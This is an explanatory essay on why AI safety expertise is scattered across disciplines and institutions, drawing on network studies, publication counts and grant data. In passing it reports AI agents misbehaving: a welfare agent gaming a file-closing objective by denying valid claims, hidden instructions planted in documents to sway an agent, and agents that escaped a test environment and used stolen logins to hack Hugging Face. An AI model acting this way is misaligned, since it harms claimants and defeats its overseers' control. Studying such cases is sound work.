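# Why national AI safety expertise is scattered, and what community-building has achieved in comparable fields

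## What AI safety expertise is and who holds it

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from AI systems. The harms range from failures that happen today, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, to the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than they are. Preventing them takes computer scientists, lawyers, economists and social scientists, who work in universities, AI companies, government agencies and non-profit organisations. A country can have skilled people in all of these places but no regular way of bringing them together to work on the same problem.

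In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the wide definition, under which a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They also show that people in the field often use the term more narrowly. Some reserve it for catastrophes that future systems might cause, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. One definition they cite, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calls AI safety "an area of machine learning research". That definition excludes a lawyer who works out who must compensate the victim of an AI error.

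The choice of definition matters because a discipline's boundary influences who reads whom, who collaborates, and whom governments consult as experts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also supports a wide definition, based on an analysis of existing safety research that found many motives besides fear of human extinction. But a wide definition includes more people in more places, which makes the field harder to count and makes it look more scattered than a narrow definition would.

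### One case, four disciplines

Suppose a government department uses an AI agent to decide welfare claims. (An AI agent is a system that uses tools such as databases and email to carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight.) An AI company trained the underlying model, a contractor built the agent on top of it, and department staff review a sample of the decisions. After some months, the agent starts denying valid claims.

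Computer scientists can find out how often this happens and under what conditions. They can give the agent claims whose correct outcomes they already know and count its mistakes, then change one detail at a time, such as the language of the applicant's letter, to see which change alters the decision. They may find an alignment problem, meaning that the system does not use its abilities as people intended. Perhaps the contractor tuned the agent to close files quickly, and a denial closes a file just as an approval does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem more generally, explaining that the objective developers train a model on often captures only part of what they want.

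Computer scientists may be unable to explain a particular denial. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is still unreliable, and researchers often cannot trace how one input led to one output. A good score before launch would not have ruled the problem out either. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

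This testing depends on knowing which claims are valid, and that is a question for lawyers. They can say what the statute entitles a person to, whether the department may leave the decision to a machine, and what reasons it must give a person it turns down. They can also work on liability, the rules about who must pay for harm, where the law is unsettled. The model developer, contractor, department and staff all contributed to the result, and it is difficult to trace a harm to any one design choice, especially when companies do not publish how they manage risk. A lawyer who wants to sue the contractor therefore needs evidence that only a technical investigation can supply.

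An economist would look at who loses money when the agent makes a mistake. If the department pays the contractor for each claim closed, a wrongful denial costs the contractor nothing. The department saves a payment, at least for a while, and the household, which signed neither contract, bears the whole loss. Economists call this a market failure because the price of the product leaves out part of its cost to society. They can propose a remedy, such as a penalty for each wrongful denial, and predict how firms will respond. Competition worsens the problem, since a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

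Social scientists study how people behave around the machine. The staff who check the sample may simply agree with the machine, a habit known as automation bias. Some claimants will appeal while others give up, perhaps because they cannot read the letter or assume the computer must be right. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records a September 2024 meeting where academics and civil society leaders advised staff of the US government's AI safety institute that anthropologists and linguists should help design tests of AI models. They gave the example of languages with few speakers online, where engineers may miss nuances that change what a model's answer means.

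An invented example shows how much these people depend on each other. Each month, 10,000 valid claims arrive and the agent denies 500 of them, an error rate of 5%. Only one in ten of the people wrongly denied appeals, and all who appeal win. The department's records therefore show 50 errors, or 0.5%, and an engineer who relies on them will underestimate the error rate tenfold. If each wrongful denial costs a household £2,000, a contractor who pays that amount for every proven error pays £100,000 a month for £1 million of harm. Making the contractor bear the full cost would take a penalty of £20,000 per proven error, and whether a court would enforce that is again a legal question. The economist needs the appeal rate from the social scientist and the error rate from the engineer, who needs the definition of an error from the lawyer.

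Some faults are simpler than this. If a software update made the agent misread dates, an engineer could fix it without help from other fields. But several writers hold that complicated cases are the norm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) presents safety as a property of a whole system of people, organisations and technology, and draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that one person's bad decision leads to an accident only where the structure around that person allows it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites Leveson's list of what safety engineers must consider, including managers' attitudes, operators' psychology and the effect of the courts on accident investigations. These arguments come from the history of disasters in other industries. They make a good case that mixed expertise is necessary, but they don't measure how much harm a mixed team prevents.

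There is also no agreed method yet for combining the four kinds of answer. Adam Russell, an anthropologist who directed the AI division of an institute at the University of Southern California, told McQuiston (2023), in *Beyond ChatGPT*, that the field resembled the early days of chemistry, with people mixing things to see what would happen and nobody having a periodic table.

### Where the knowledge sits

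The welfare case also shows how knowledge differs between institutions, even within a single discipline. A computer scientist at a university and one at an AI company may have the same degree but know quite different things.

AI companies know what data they used for training, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests. The company behind the welfare agent might have known that its model made more mistakes with handwritten letters. It also has systems more capable than any it sells. Outsiders cannot make up for their lack of access by building a comparable model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

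Universities have all four disciplines on one campus, and their researchers can follow a question for years without a product to sell. Russell, who ran a university research division at the time and so was not neutral, argued that these researchers can aim at knowledge and the social good, whereas a company must think about engagement and licences. The main things academics lack are access to the newest models and the computing power to study how training shapes them.

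Regulators know the complaints, the statutes and what a court will accept. In Australia, for example, the government relies largely on general laws about privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination, so a harm caused by AI may fall to any of several agencies. Few of those agencies would have reason to employ people who can examine how a model works internally. Australia's AI Safety Institute is responsible for supplying them with technical information.

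Security agencies, such as the Australian Signals Directorate, track what hostile states and criminals attempt, and they keep much of it secret. If someone were hiding instructions in uploaded documents to make the welfare agent approve false claims, such an agency might notice first but be the least free to discuss it. Non-profits such as advice charities, by contrast, meet the people who never appealed, so they are the only bodies in this case that see the 450 missing errors directly. Participants at the American session in 2024 recommended shared templates and a common database for reports of AI harm, so that independent analysts could use what such groups see.

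### Institutes, reports, forums and networks

Governments have tried to close some of these gaps by setting up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute, it is part of a government department and often tests new models before their public release. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest test of hacking ability, a simulated company network that its staff had spent five months building. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in just over five hours with no human help, though the network had no defenders and the model ran without its usual safeguards. Few university groups could have run that experiment, and a company testing its own product would have had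 less credibility.

The British institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make a company hand one over. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access took 17 days to return. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the American counterpart's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one, and reports that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

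The other common reference point is the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarizes the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and how to manage them. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for it in November 2023, the British government commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and was written by 96 experts, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (Bengio, 2025). The second edition came out in February 2026 and had more than 100 contributors. Staff from the British institute and from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat for both. The writers control the content and make no policy recommendations.

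The two editions differ in ways that affect who counts as an expert. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition drops these and covers only risks that arise with the most capable systems, partly because a separate United Nations panel now exists. The United States had a representative on the first advisory panel but is not among the countries listed on the second. The pace of AI progress has also been a difficulty. In 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had to issue an update between editions.

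A report of this kind pools what experts have already written, but reading one does not put the lawyer in the welfare case in touch with an engineer who could help. Meetings and networks inside a country are meant to do that. A national forum is a recurring meeting that brings together one country's researchers, officials, companies and civil society to discuss AI safety. Australia has one, sponsored by its AI safety institute. A standing network is a lasting arrangement with members, money or staff that links institutions between meetings.

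At a forum, the welfare lawyer and the engineer might have coffee and exchange addresses. When the denials begin eight months later, the lawyer may not remember the engineer, or the engineer may not have time. In a standing network, somebody has the job of answering the lawyer's call on an ordinary working day, and perhaps a budget to pay for a week of the engineer's time.

Institutes in nine countries and the European Union have built a network of this second kind. They founded it in November 2024 and have tested models together since. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first joint guidance, on how to run and compare tests. The American session of 2024, by contrast, was a single meeting. Its participants asked the US institute for more transparency. By August 2026, members of Congress were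 asking why the institute's successor had stopped publishing its test reports. The meeting may have had benefits that nobody recorded, but it left no one responsible for following up the request.

Organisers of a forum or network can usually show that events were full and people made new contacts, but it is much harder to find out whether fewer valid claims go unpaid as a result. This leaves two questions about a country's AI safety expertise: why it stays scattered when so many people can see the harm, and whether anyone has shown that bringing the experts together improves safety.

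## How scattered the expertise is, and how it is measured

Researchers mostly measure how scattered experts are by looking at who writes papers with whom. A joint paper is public, usually lists its authors' employers, and is fairly good evidence that the authors worked together.

### Networks, links and chance

A co-authorship network is a map of researchers in which a line joins any two people who have written a paper together. Suppose Amira, an engineer, has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written another with Chloe, a lawyer. Amira and Chloe have not written a paper together, but the shortest path between them is two steps long. If nobody else connects the engineers to the lawyers, Ben is a bridge author, a researcher whose papers connect otherwise separate groups.

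The usual measure of separation is homophily, the share of links that join people of the same group. A homophily of 80% among engineers and lawyers would mean that four links in five join two engineers or two lawyers. Whether that is a deep division depends on how many engineers and lawyers there are.

Imagine that people choose co-authors blindly, without caring about profession. If engineers make up a share p of the network, the chance that both ends of a link are engineers is p², and the chance that both are lawyers is (1 − p)². Blind choice therefore produces a homophily of

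p² + (1 − p)²

With equal numbers of engineers and lawyers, this comes to 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%. With nine engineers to every lawyer, it comes to 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, so a homophily of 80% would mean that they mix slightly more than chance predicts.

A statistic called assortativity corrects for this. If H is the homophily in the real network and B is the homophily expected by chance, assortativity is (H − B) / (1 − B). It is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when nobody connects outside their own group. A homophily of 83% gives an assortativity of 0.66 when the groups are equal, but only 0.06 when one group makes up 90% of the network.

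Real networks don't fit the formula neatly, because some people have hundreds of co-authors and others have two. Researchers deal with this by keeping every link in place, shuffling the group labels at random, and measuring again, many times over. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) did this for race and gender in computer science. It found strong sorting by race among White, East Asian and Indian researchers. It did not confirm earlier findings that men tend to write with men, and suggested that those studies may not have controlled properly for the shape of the network, though computer science may also differ from other fields.

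### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

The largest co-authorship study of people who work on harm from AI is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). It compares the community that works on keeping capable systems reliable and under control, which Roytburg and Miller call AI safety, with the community that works on present harms such as bias and surveillance, which they call AI ethics. Both communities belong to AI safety under the wide definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, so under that definition a gap between them is a gap inside the field.

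Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics or security. They searched these for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics. Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to screen each one by its title and abstract. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by its balance of safety and ethics keywords, and labelled each author from the scores of their papers. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

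In that network, 83.1% of links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. The study compared this with random networks and reported that chance could not explain it, but did not give the share expected by chance. The network has 1,233 authors with only safety keywords and 1,003 with only ethics keywords, so if links formed at random, about 51% would join two researchers from the same group. That gives an assortativity of about 0.66, which is strong sorting.

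These two groups make up less than half of the network. The other 2,328 authors, or 51%, have keywords from both lists, and the homophily figures don't seem to include their links. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. Out of every 1,000 links, 831 stay inside a community and 169 cross. To match these percentages, 469 of the 831 must join two safety researchers and the other 362 must join two ethics researchers, which leaves no links for authors with keywords from both lists.

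So Roytburg and Miller either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each to the nearer side, and they do not explain which. If they left out the mixed authors, the 83.1% describes a minority of the network and omits the people most likely to work across the divide. If they assigned them to a side, a researcher who does 55% of her work in safety counts simply as a safety researcher. The chance figure is about 51% in both cases, so the sorting is real among the links they counted, but it may be a good deal weaker in the whole network.

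However, the mixed label is crude and probably exaggerates how many people work in both areas. The safety list includes words as common as "testing", "validation" and "human feedback", so a fairness researcher whose abstract mentions validation once can be counted as a mixed author even if they have never met a safety researcher.

Roytburg and Miller also measured paths and bridges, and for these they did print what happens when the labels are shuffled.

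| Measure | Real network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Links inside one community | 83.1% | about 51% (from the author counts) |
| Safety-ethics pairs within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Safety-ethics paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Safety-ethics paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The difference in distance is statistically solid but small. Within five steps, 23.6% of safety pairs can reach each other, compared with 16.9% of mixed pairs (one safety researcher and one ethics researcher) and only 15.0% of ethics pairs. At seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and pairs from one community is only one percentage point and no longer statistically significant. Most pairs are far apart whatever they work on, and ethics researchers seem to be scattered among themselves as well as separated from safety researchers.

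The figures on bridges between the communities are described in the most dramatic terms and have the weakest support. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between safety and ethics depends on a small elite. But when they shuffled the labels, the same people sat on 52.9% of the paths, because someone with hundreds of co-authors will be on the shortest path between almost any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. Their abstract in the July 2026 conference proceedings still includes a version of this claim, that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of bridging connections. The nearest figure in their results is for the top 5% of authors, not papers, and chance accounts for all but 1.7 percentage points of it.

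In their test of fragility, deleting the 100 most connected authors cut the share of paths running through the top 1% from 58.0% to zero. The share also fell to zero when they shuffled the labels, so this result isn't evidence about safety and ethics in particular either.

Two of their other results better support the idea of fragile bridges. In networks where every author kept the same number of links but got random partners, the top 1% of authors lay on only 38.3% of the paths, so hubs matter more in the real network than their number of links alone would explain. The hubs seem to connect the whole field, including safety researchers to one another. When Roytburg and Miller deleted the 400 most connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that these authors cross the divide more often than their colleagues.

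### A hand-picked sample

Social science doctoral students at Columbia University drew a map on which AI safety looks much better connected. They collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand instead of searching conferences by keyword. They started from landmark papers, followed discussion on social media and research forums, and checked their selection against reading lists such as a Harvard course syllabus and a textbook's references. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

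More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected component, meaning that a chain of co-authors links any two of them. The students also measured assortativity, here the tendency of universities, companies and other types of institution to work with their own kind. It was 0.087, close to what chance would give. They likened the field to a trading zone where different types of institution exchange knowledge, money and computing power while keeping their autonomy.

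People with more than one affiliation do much to connect the field. They make up less than 10% of authors but more than 60% of the quarter who most often lie on the shortest paths between others. Most of them moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities ranked above them on a measure of how well connected an institution's partners are. Assortativity for the whole field can therefore be near zero even when companies collaborate little with outsiders.

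The two maps differ partly because they measure different things. The 0.66 for Roytburg and Miller's network measures sorting by topic, and the Columbia students' 0.087 measures sorting by type of employer. Both could be right if, for example, university and company researchers write together on deception in AI models but neither group writes with people who study bias in hiring software.

The choice of papers matters at least as much. A collection that starts from what AI safety researchers regard as their classics will contain few authors from the ethics side, so it could hardly show a split between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller took 1,349 of their 6,442 papers from two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness, so they were bound to find a group of people who publish there.

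The number of authors per paper also affects how connected a sample looks. The Columbia collection has about nine distinct authors per paper, compared with about three in the conference papers. A paper by thirty people creates 435 links between authors, and a few such papers can connect most of a small sample. Being in the same component is also a weak form of connection, because two authors in it may be linked only through a chain of twenty people.

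When the students asked for comments, several researchers objected to the sample. One noted that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection contained, and guessed that adding the publication lists of similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. These programmes borrow mentors from universities and companies, and their trainees often list a university as their affiliation, so universities might look central because they get credit for work done elsewhere. Another critic complained that the selection rule reflected one community's idea of its own canon and shaped the conclusions.

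The students agreed that a larger sample would be a useful check and planned to make one. They defended picking by hand, arguing that keywords distort the picture of a field that draws on so many disciplines. The mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network suggest that they have a point. The students had not yet compared AI safety with another field, so nobody can tell from their map whether 0.087 is unusual.

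### Counting papers and people by country

Neither map gives information on individual countries. The main source for that is the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project linked to Georgetown University that tracks AI research. ETO's *AI safety* counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 by the country of their authors' institutions. The United States has 11,829 articles, or 21% of the world total, and China has 6,772, or 12%. Australia is seventh with 1,186, about 2%, though its articles have the most citations on average among the top ten countries.

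These numbers depend heavily on a classifier, a model trained to recognise AI safety articles. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes the definition as broad, and on technical matters it is, covering robustness, bias, explainability, testing and more. But it excludes arguments about what fairness ought to mean, and articles on public policy are unlikely to qualify because they mostly aim to change other people's incentives. In the case of the welfare agent that wrongly denies claims, the engineer's tests would count, but a lawyer's article on who must pay for the wrongful denials, or an economist's on penalties for the contractor, might well not.

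The estimates can change substantially between editions of the data. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, reports about 45,000 articles, of which 30%, or roughly 13,500, are American. The newer edition covers a window that starts and ends a year later, yet it has fewer American articles and an American share of 21%. American research on AI safety surely did not shrink like that, because the field was growing fast, so the underlying data or the classifier probably changed. ETO advises readers to treat the numbers as estimates.

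Other counts rank countries differently. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy and fairness as well as safety, at six large conferences. In 2025 China had 812 of these, the United States 394 and Australia 84. A year earlier the United States had led China by 788 to 322. Stanford HAI notes that the reversal fits China's lead in AI publishing generally. Still, the one-year swing looks too large to come only from changes in what researchers were doing, and it is a poor basis for judging how much expertise a country has.

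The topics of papers at the big machine learning conferences give at least a hint about disciplines. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences between 2019 and mid-2026 by their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 as AI safety, and the share rose from 0.3% of papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only 26 of the 2,328, about 1%, were mainly about policy and governance, against 657 on interpretability alone. Lawyers and economists have their own journals and little reason to submit to a machine learning conference, so the 1% doesn't show what share of AI safety experts work on policy. A study that looks only at such conferences will miss nearly all of the experts who do.

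A tally from September 2025 estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy, a far more even split than in the conference papers. The total is rough, because the compiler listed more than a hundred organisations and guessed the number of relevant staff at each from team pages and publications.

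People who worked at these places corrected some of the guesses. The tally listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It listed 25 people working on policy and governance at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone from the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. Critics also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. The most important objection was that the tally counted only people employed at organisations that describe themselves as doing AI safety, which leaves out a professor of computer science or law who spends half the week on the subject.

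A headcount based on a list of safety organisations may miss many people. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers that *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked in full had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. The field is growing mostly outside the listed organisations, so such a headcount probably falls further behind each year. A spring 2026 estimate was that research fellowships alone would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, about twice the entire 2025 headcount, though some of them will leave the field.

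### What a national map would need

The 2025 tally does not give a country for any of its organisations. Australia, whose forum and institute often come up in discussions of national coordination, has a count of articles but no published census of the people who wrote them. The nearest thing is a poll, reported by Cyber Daily, in which the charity Good Ancestors asked 139 professionals with AI safety and policy expertise about their hopes and worries for Australia's planned AI safety institute. That figure counts only the respondents and does not show how many other experts there were, which disciplines they came from, or whether they knew each other.

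Nobody seems to have measured, for Australia or any other country, how often computer scientists, lawyers, economists and social scientists work together on AI safety. The existing method would need little adapting. With more than two groups, the homophily expected by chance is the sum of the squares of the groups' shares. Suppose a country had 200 experts, of whom 120 were computer scientists, 40 lawyers, 20 economists and 20 social scientists. If they chose collaborators at random, homophily would be 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 42%. If 60% of actual links stayed within one discipline, the assortativity would be 0.31, which is noticeable sorting but much less than Roytburg and Miller's figures imply for safety and ethics.

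Choosing the papers would be the hard part. The sample would have to include law and economics journals and government reports, and someone would have to decide which articles on consumer protection or insurance count as AI safety. Lawyers also tend to write alone, so a legal scholar who advises engineers every week but publishes alone would appear on the map as an isolated dot.

Even a perfect set of papers would leave out many relevant experts, because the regulator who knows the complaints, the analyst at a security agency and the adviser at a welfare charity may never publish. To find them, a researcher would need to look at who sits on the same committees, who moves between employers and which organisations share projects. Failing that, the researcher could ask a sample of experts whom they would call if an AI system started to do harm, and count how many named someone from another profession.

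## Why the expertise stays scattered

Suppose the engineer and the lawyer from the welfare case have met and want to study wrongful denials together. They still need a grant, a way to work from two universities, and a journal that will help both of them get promoted. If the engineer then takes a job at an AI company, she may not be free to tell the lawyer what she learns there. At each stage, it is easier to work with colleagues from one's own field.

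### Winning a grant

Australia has unusually good evidence on this. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme is a single national competition covering every academic field, and the council provided the rejected proposals as well as the successful ones. Most studies of funding have no access to rejected proposals.

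Applicants must describe their project with one or more of 1,238 research codes and give each code a percentage weight. The codes form a tree. Phylogeny, for example, belongs to the evolutionary biology group, which belongs to the biological sciences division. Bromham and colleagues took a measure that ecologists use for biodiversity and treated the codes as species. A proposal scores higher if its codes lie far apart on the tree and have similar weights. The score, which they call interdisciplinary distance, runs from 0 for a single code to 1 for an even mix of codes that are as unrelated as possible. With two codes it reduces to

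4 × p × (1 − p) × d

where p is the weight of one code and d is the distance between the two, from 0 to 1. Computing and law are separate divisions, so d is 1. An even split between them scores 1, while a computing project with 10% law scores 0.36.

On the line that Bromham and colleagues fitted to the data, a single-code proposal has a 20.5% chance of funding, a proposal with a score of 0.36 has an 18.2% chance, and one with a score of 1 has a 14.7% chance. The engineer and the lawyer would thus lose more than a quarter of their chance by sharing the project equally, and could recover over half of that loss by presenting it as a computing project with a small legal component.

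The penalty remained when Bromham and colleagues controlled for the number of investigators, the main field and the type of university. They also considered a harmless explanation, that a mixed proposal gets the average of its fields' success rates. If that were true, fields with low success rates should gain from mixing, but nearly every field lost.

The data can't show whether reviewers treated good interdisciplinary proposals unfairly or whether those proposals were weaker. Bammer takes both possibilities seriously in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* Bammer had worked on whether doctors should prescribe heroin to dependent users. The whole project depended on an estimate of the number of users, which demographers would find routine. The welfare study has the same problem, because counting how many claimants appeal is dull social science, but nobody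 can work out the cost of the agent's mistakes without it.

A senator later asked the Australian Research Council what it had done about the finding. The council replied in *Interdisciplinary projects* that applicants could now mark a proposal as interdisciplinary and that it was recruiting assessors with mixed expertise. In 2017, 18.5% of marked proposals succeeded, compared with 18.7% of all proposals.

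That is weak evidence that the penalty had gone. Marked proposals made up 59% of the funded projects, so the council was comparing their success rate with an overall rate that included them. The unmarked proposals must have succeeded about 19% of the time, so the gap is still small. The larger difficulty is that a biochemist who works with a geneticist can tick the box as readily as an engineer who works with a lawyer, while the 2016 penalty grew with the distance between fields. The figures also cover all the council's schemes, not only Discovery.

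The Australian Research Council promised to include interdisciplinary data in its selection reports. Its *DP25 selection report*, on Discovery grants starting in 2025, breaks success down by discipline, university and gender but has no figure for interdisciplinary proposals. The council still used five discipline panels in that round, and it classes each project by its main field-of-research code. An economist and a computer scientist who apply together will therefore probably face a panel that mostly knows one of their fields.

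Review panels may be a large part of the trouble. Bammer argued that reviewers from single disciplines cannot judge how a project would combine disciplines. For *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) observed grant panels at a range of funding organisations and interviewed their members. Panellists tended to assess only part of an interdisciplinary proposal and to favour their own way of doing research, and discussion could reinforce these tendencies. The European programme COST has no panels. It pools all proposals and matches reviewers to the research areas each applicant names, up to five. Seeber (2022) reports in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* that interdisciplinarity made no difference to scores there. Seeber acknowledges that this result may not apply to ordinary research grants, because COST funds networks that link researchers in different countries.

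*Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, an analysis of 44,419 grants from the British research councils, found that such researchers' papers had less impact in the short run but that their funding was better over the long term. The data cover only grants that the councils awarded, so they leave out anyone who never won one and went back to a conventional field such as contract law.

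### Working from two universities

If the pair do get their grant, they face coordination costs, the time and effort of working together. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects produced more new knowledge, more tools and more trained students when the investigators divided responsibility for tasks and deliberately shared knowledge. Projects that spanned more universities did less of this and produced less.

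Cummings and Kiesler then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. Too little coordination explained the poorer results of the multi-university projects. That is fairly hopeful, since a team can hire a project manager more easily than it can bring its members to one university. But researchers were not assigned to projects at random, and a disorganised leader might both recruit too many partners and neglect them.

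Working in different places may also hinder partners more than coming from different disciplines. In an earlier study of 62 projects, published in 2005, Cummings and Kiesler found that projects involving more universities reported fewer good results, but projects involving more disciplines did not.

*Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, a later study of 549 research groups, compared the groups' publications and citations before their projects with those 5 to 9 years afterwards. Larger groups were more productive, but each extra member added less when the group included more disciplines or institutions. This favours several small mixed teams over one big one.

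Most of the obstacles to working across institutions are petty. *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) lists differences that a team has to work around, including teaching calendars, ethics approval, overhead charges, patent agreements, and promotion criteria. One researcher told Cummings and Kiesler that accounting rules and legal barriers had kept them from moving a piece of equipment to a partner university that needed it for their joint project.

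These studies covered academics. A team that includes a regulator and an AI company faces further barriers, such as procurement rules and secrecy, so it is probably harder to coordinate. Nobody seems to have measured how hard coordination is in AI safety.

### What each discipline rewards

At almost all universities, departments control hiring and promotion. Cummings and Kiesler point out that interdisciplinary centres usually rely on temporary funding and cannot appoint permanent professors. A lawyer who spends half the week at an AI safety centre still depends on the law school for a career.

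Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, followed 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and got their first tenure-track jobs at 355 American universities. They scored each person's doctoral research from 0 to 1 on how widely it ranged across fields. In the social sciences, a rise of 0.1 lowered the odds of a job at a university in the top 5% by 10.5%, so a 5% chance would fall to about 4.5%. The penalties in physics and engineering, the life sciences and health were similar or slightly larger.

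Mathematics and computing was the exception. It showed no clear penalty in the main test, although one did appear among people with doctorates from the most prestigious universities. A computer scientist in an AI safety project that combines fields may therefore risk less than an economist. People who moved out of the field of their doctorate also suffered little or no penalty. Zheng and colleagues' sample includes only people who found tenure-track jobs, and the harm to those who found none could be greater.

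Disciplines also disagree about what counts as proof. Given the engineer's finding that the agent wrongly denies 5% of valid claims, reviewers at a computer science conference would want to know how other systems do on the same test and whether anyone can rerun the code. An economist would ask how often human staff made the same mistake, because without that number she can't tell what effect using the agent had. She might compare offices that adopted the agent with offices that adopted it a year later.

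The lawyer has a different problem with the figure. Suppose the agent denies 2,000 invalid claims each month as well as the 500 valid ones. One denial in five is then wrong, but that rate would do little to help a court decide whether a particular claimant was more likely than not entitled to the money. The lawyer's best article may need no data, since it could argue from the statute that the department had no power to leave the decision to a machine. A computer science reviewer might not recognise such an article as research.

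Something similar happens in software engineering, where some researchers study the people who write code as well as the code. *Not real or too soft? (2025)* lists invalid criticism of methods and reviewers without the right expertise among the obstacles to publishing such work. The suggested remedies include asking reviewers to assess only the parts of a paper they understand and avoiding interdisciplinary research in software engineering altogether.

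The disciplines also publish at different speeds. The fastest machine learning conferences take about three months to publish a paper, while economics journals often take more than a year, so the department may have replaced the agent twice by the time the economist's article appears.

### Present harms and extreme risks

Expertise is scattered partly because researchers disagree about which harms to work on first. Most co-authorships among safety and ethics researchers are within one camp, and Roytburg and Miller connect this to two complaints the camps make about each other.

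Critics of safety research say that it distracts from present harms. They argue that work on unlikely catastrophes takes limited money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already hurts, many of them in marginalised groups, and delays justice for them.

Whether that is right depends on whether one concern displaces the other. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by showing 10,800 people various headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about bias and other present harms, which worried them more to begin with. This is good evidence about public concern, but the experiments did not test grants or researchers' working hours, which are more plainly limited. Much of the money for work on extreme risks also comes from donors who care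 about those risks, and it is unclear that they would otherwise have paid for research on bias.

The other premise, that loss of control is speculative, has become harder to defend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, an online hub where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information that would help them finish a task. Agents acting outside their developers' control now belong on the list of present harms, though the incident doesn't make human extinction likely.

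Engineers, in turn, complain that ethics research is hard to put into practice. A paper may call for justice or inclusivity without saying what anyone should change in a model or its training data. This complaint is sometimes fair, but many of the remedies were not meant for engineers. The welfare department could require a person to sign every denial, or enclose an appeal form with every letter, without changing the model. The appeal forms would also give the engineer better data on errors.

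Roytburg and Miller think that the two research programmes need each other. Researchers in both want to see inside opaque systems, though one group calls this interpretability and the other transparency, and people from both supported the 2023 call for a pause in AI research. The network data cannot show whether their disagreements keep them apart, because researchers who attend different conferences and studied under different supervisors would write few papers together even if they agreed about everything.

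### A community with its own money

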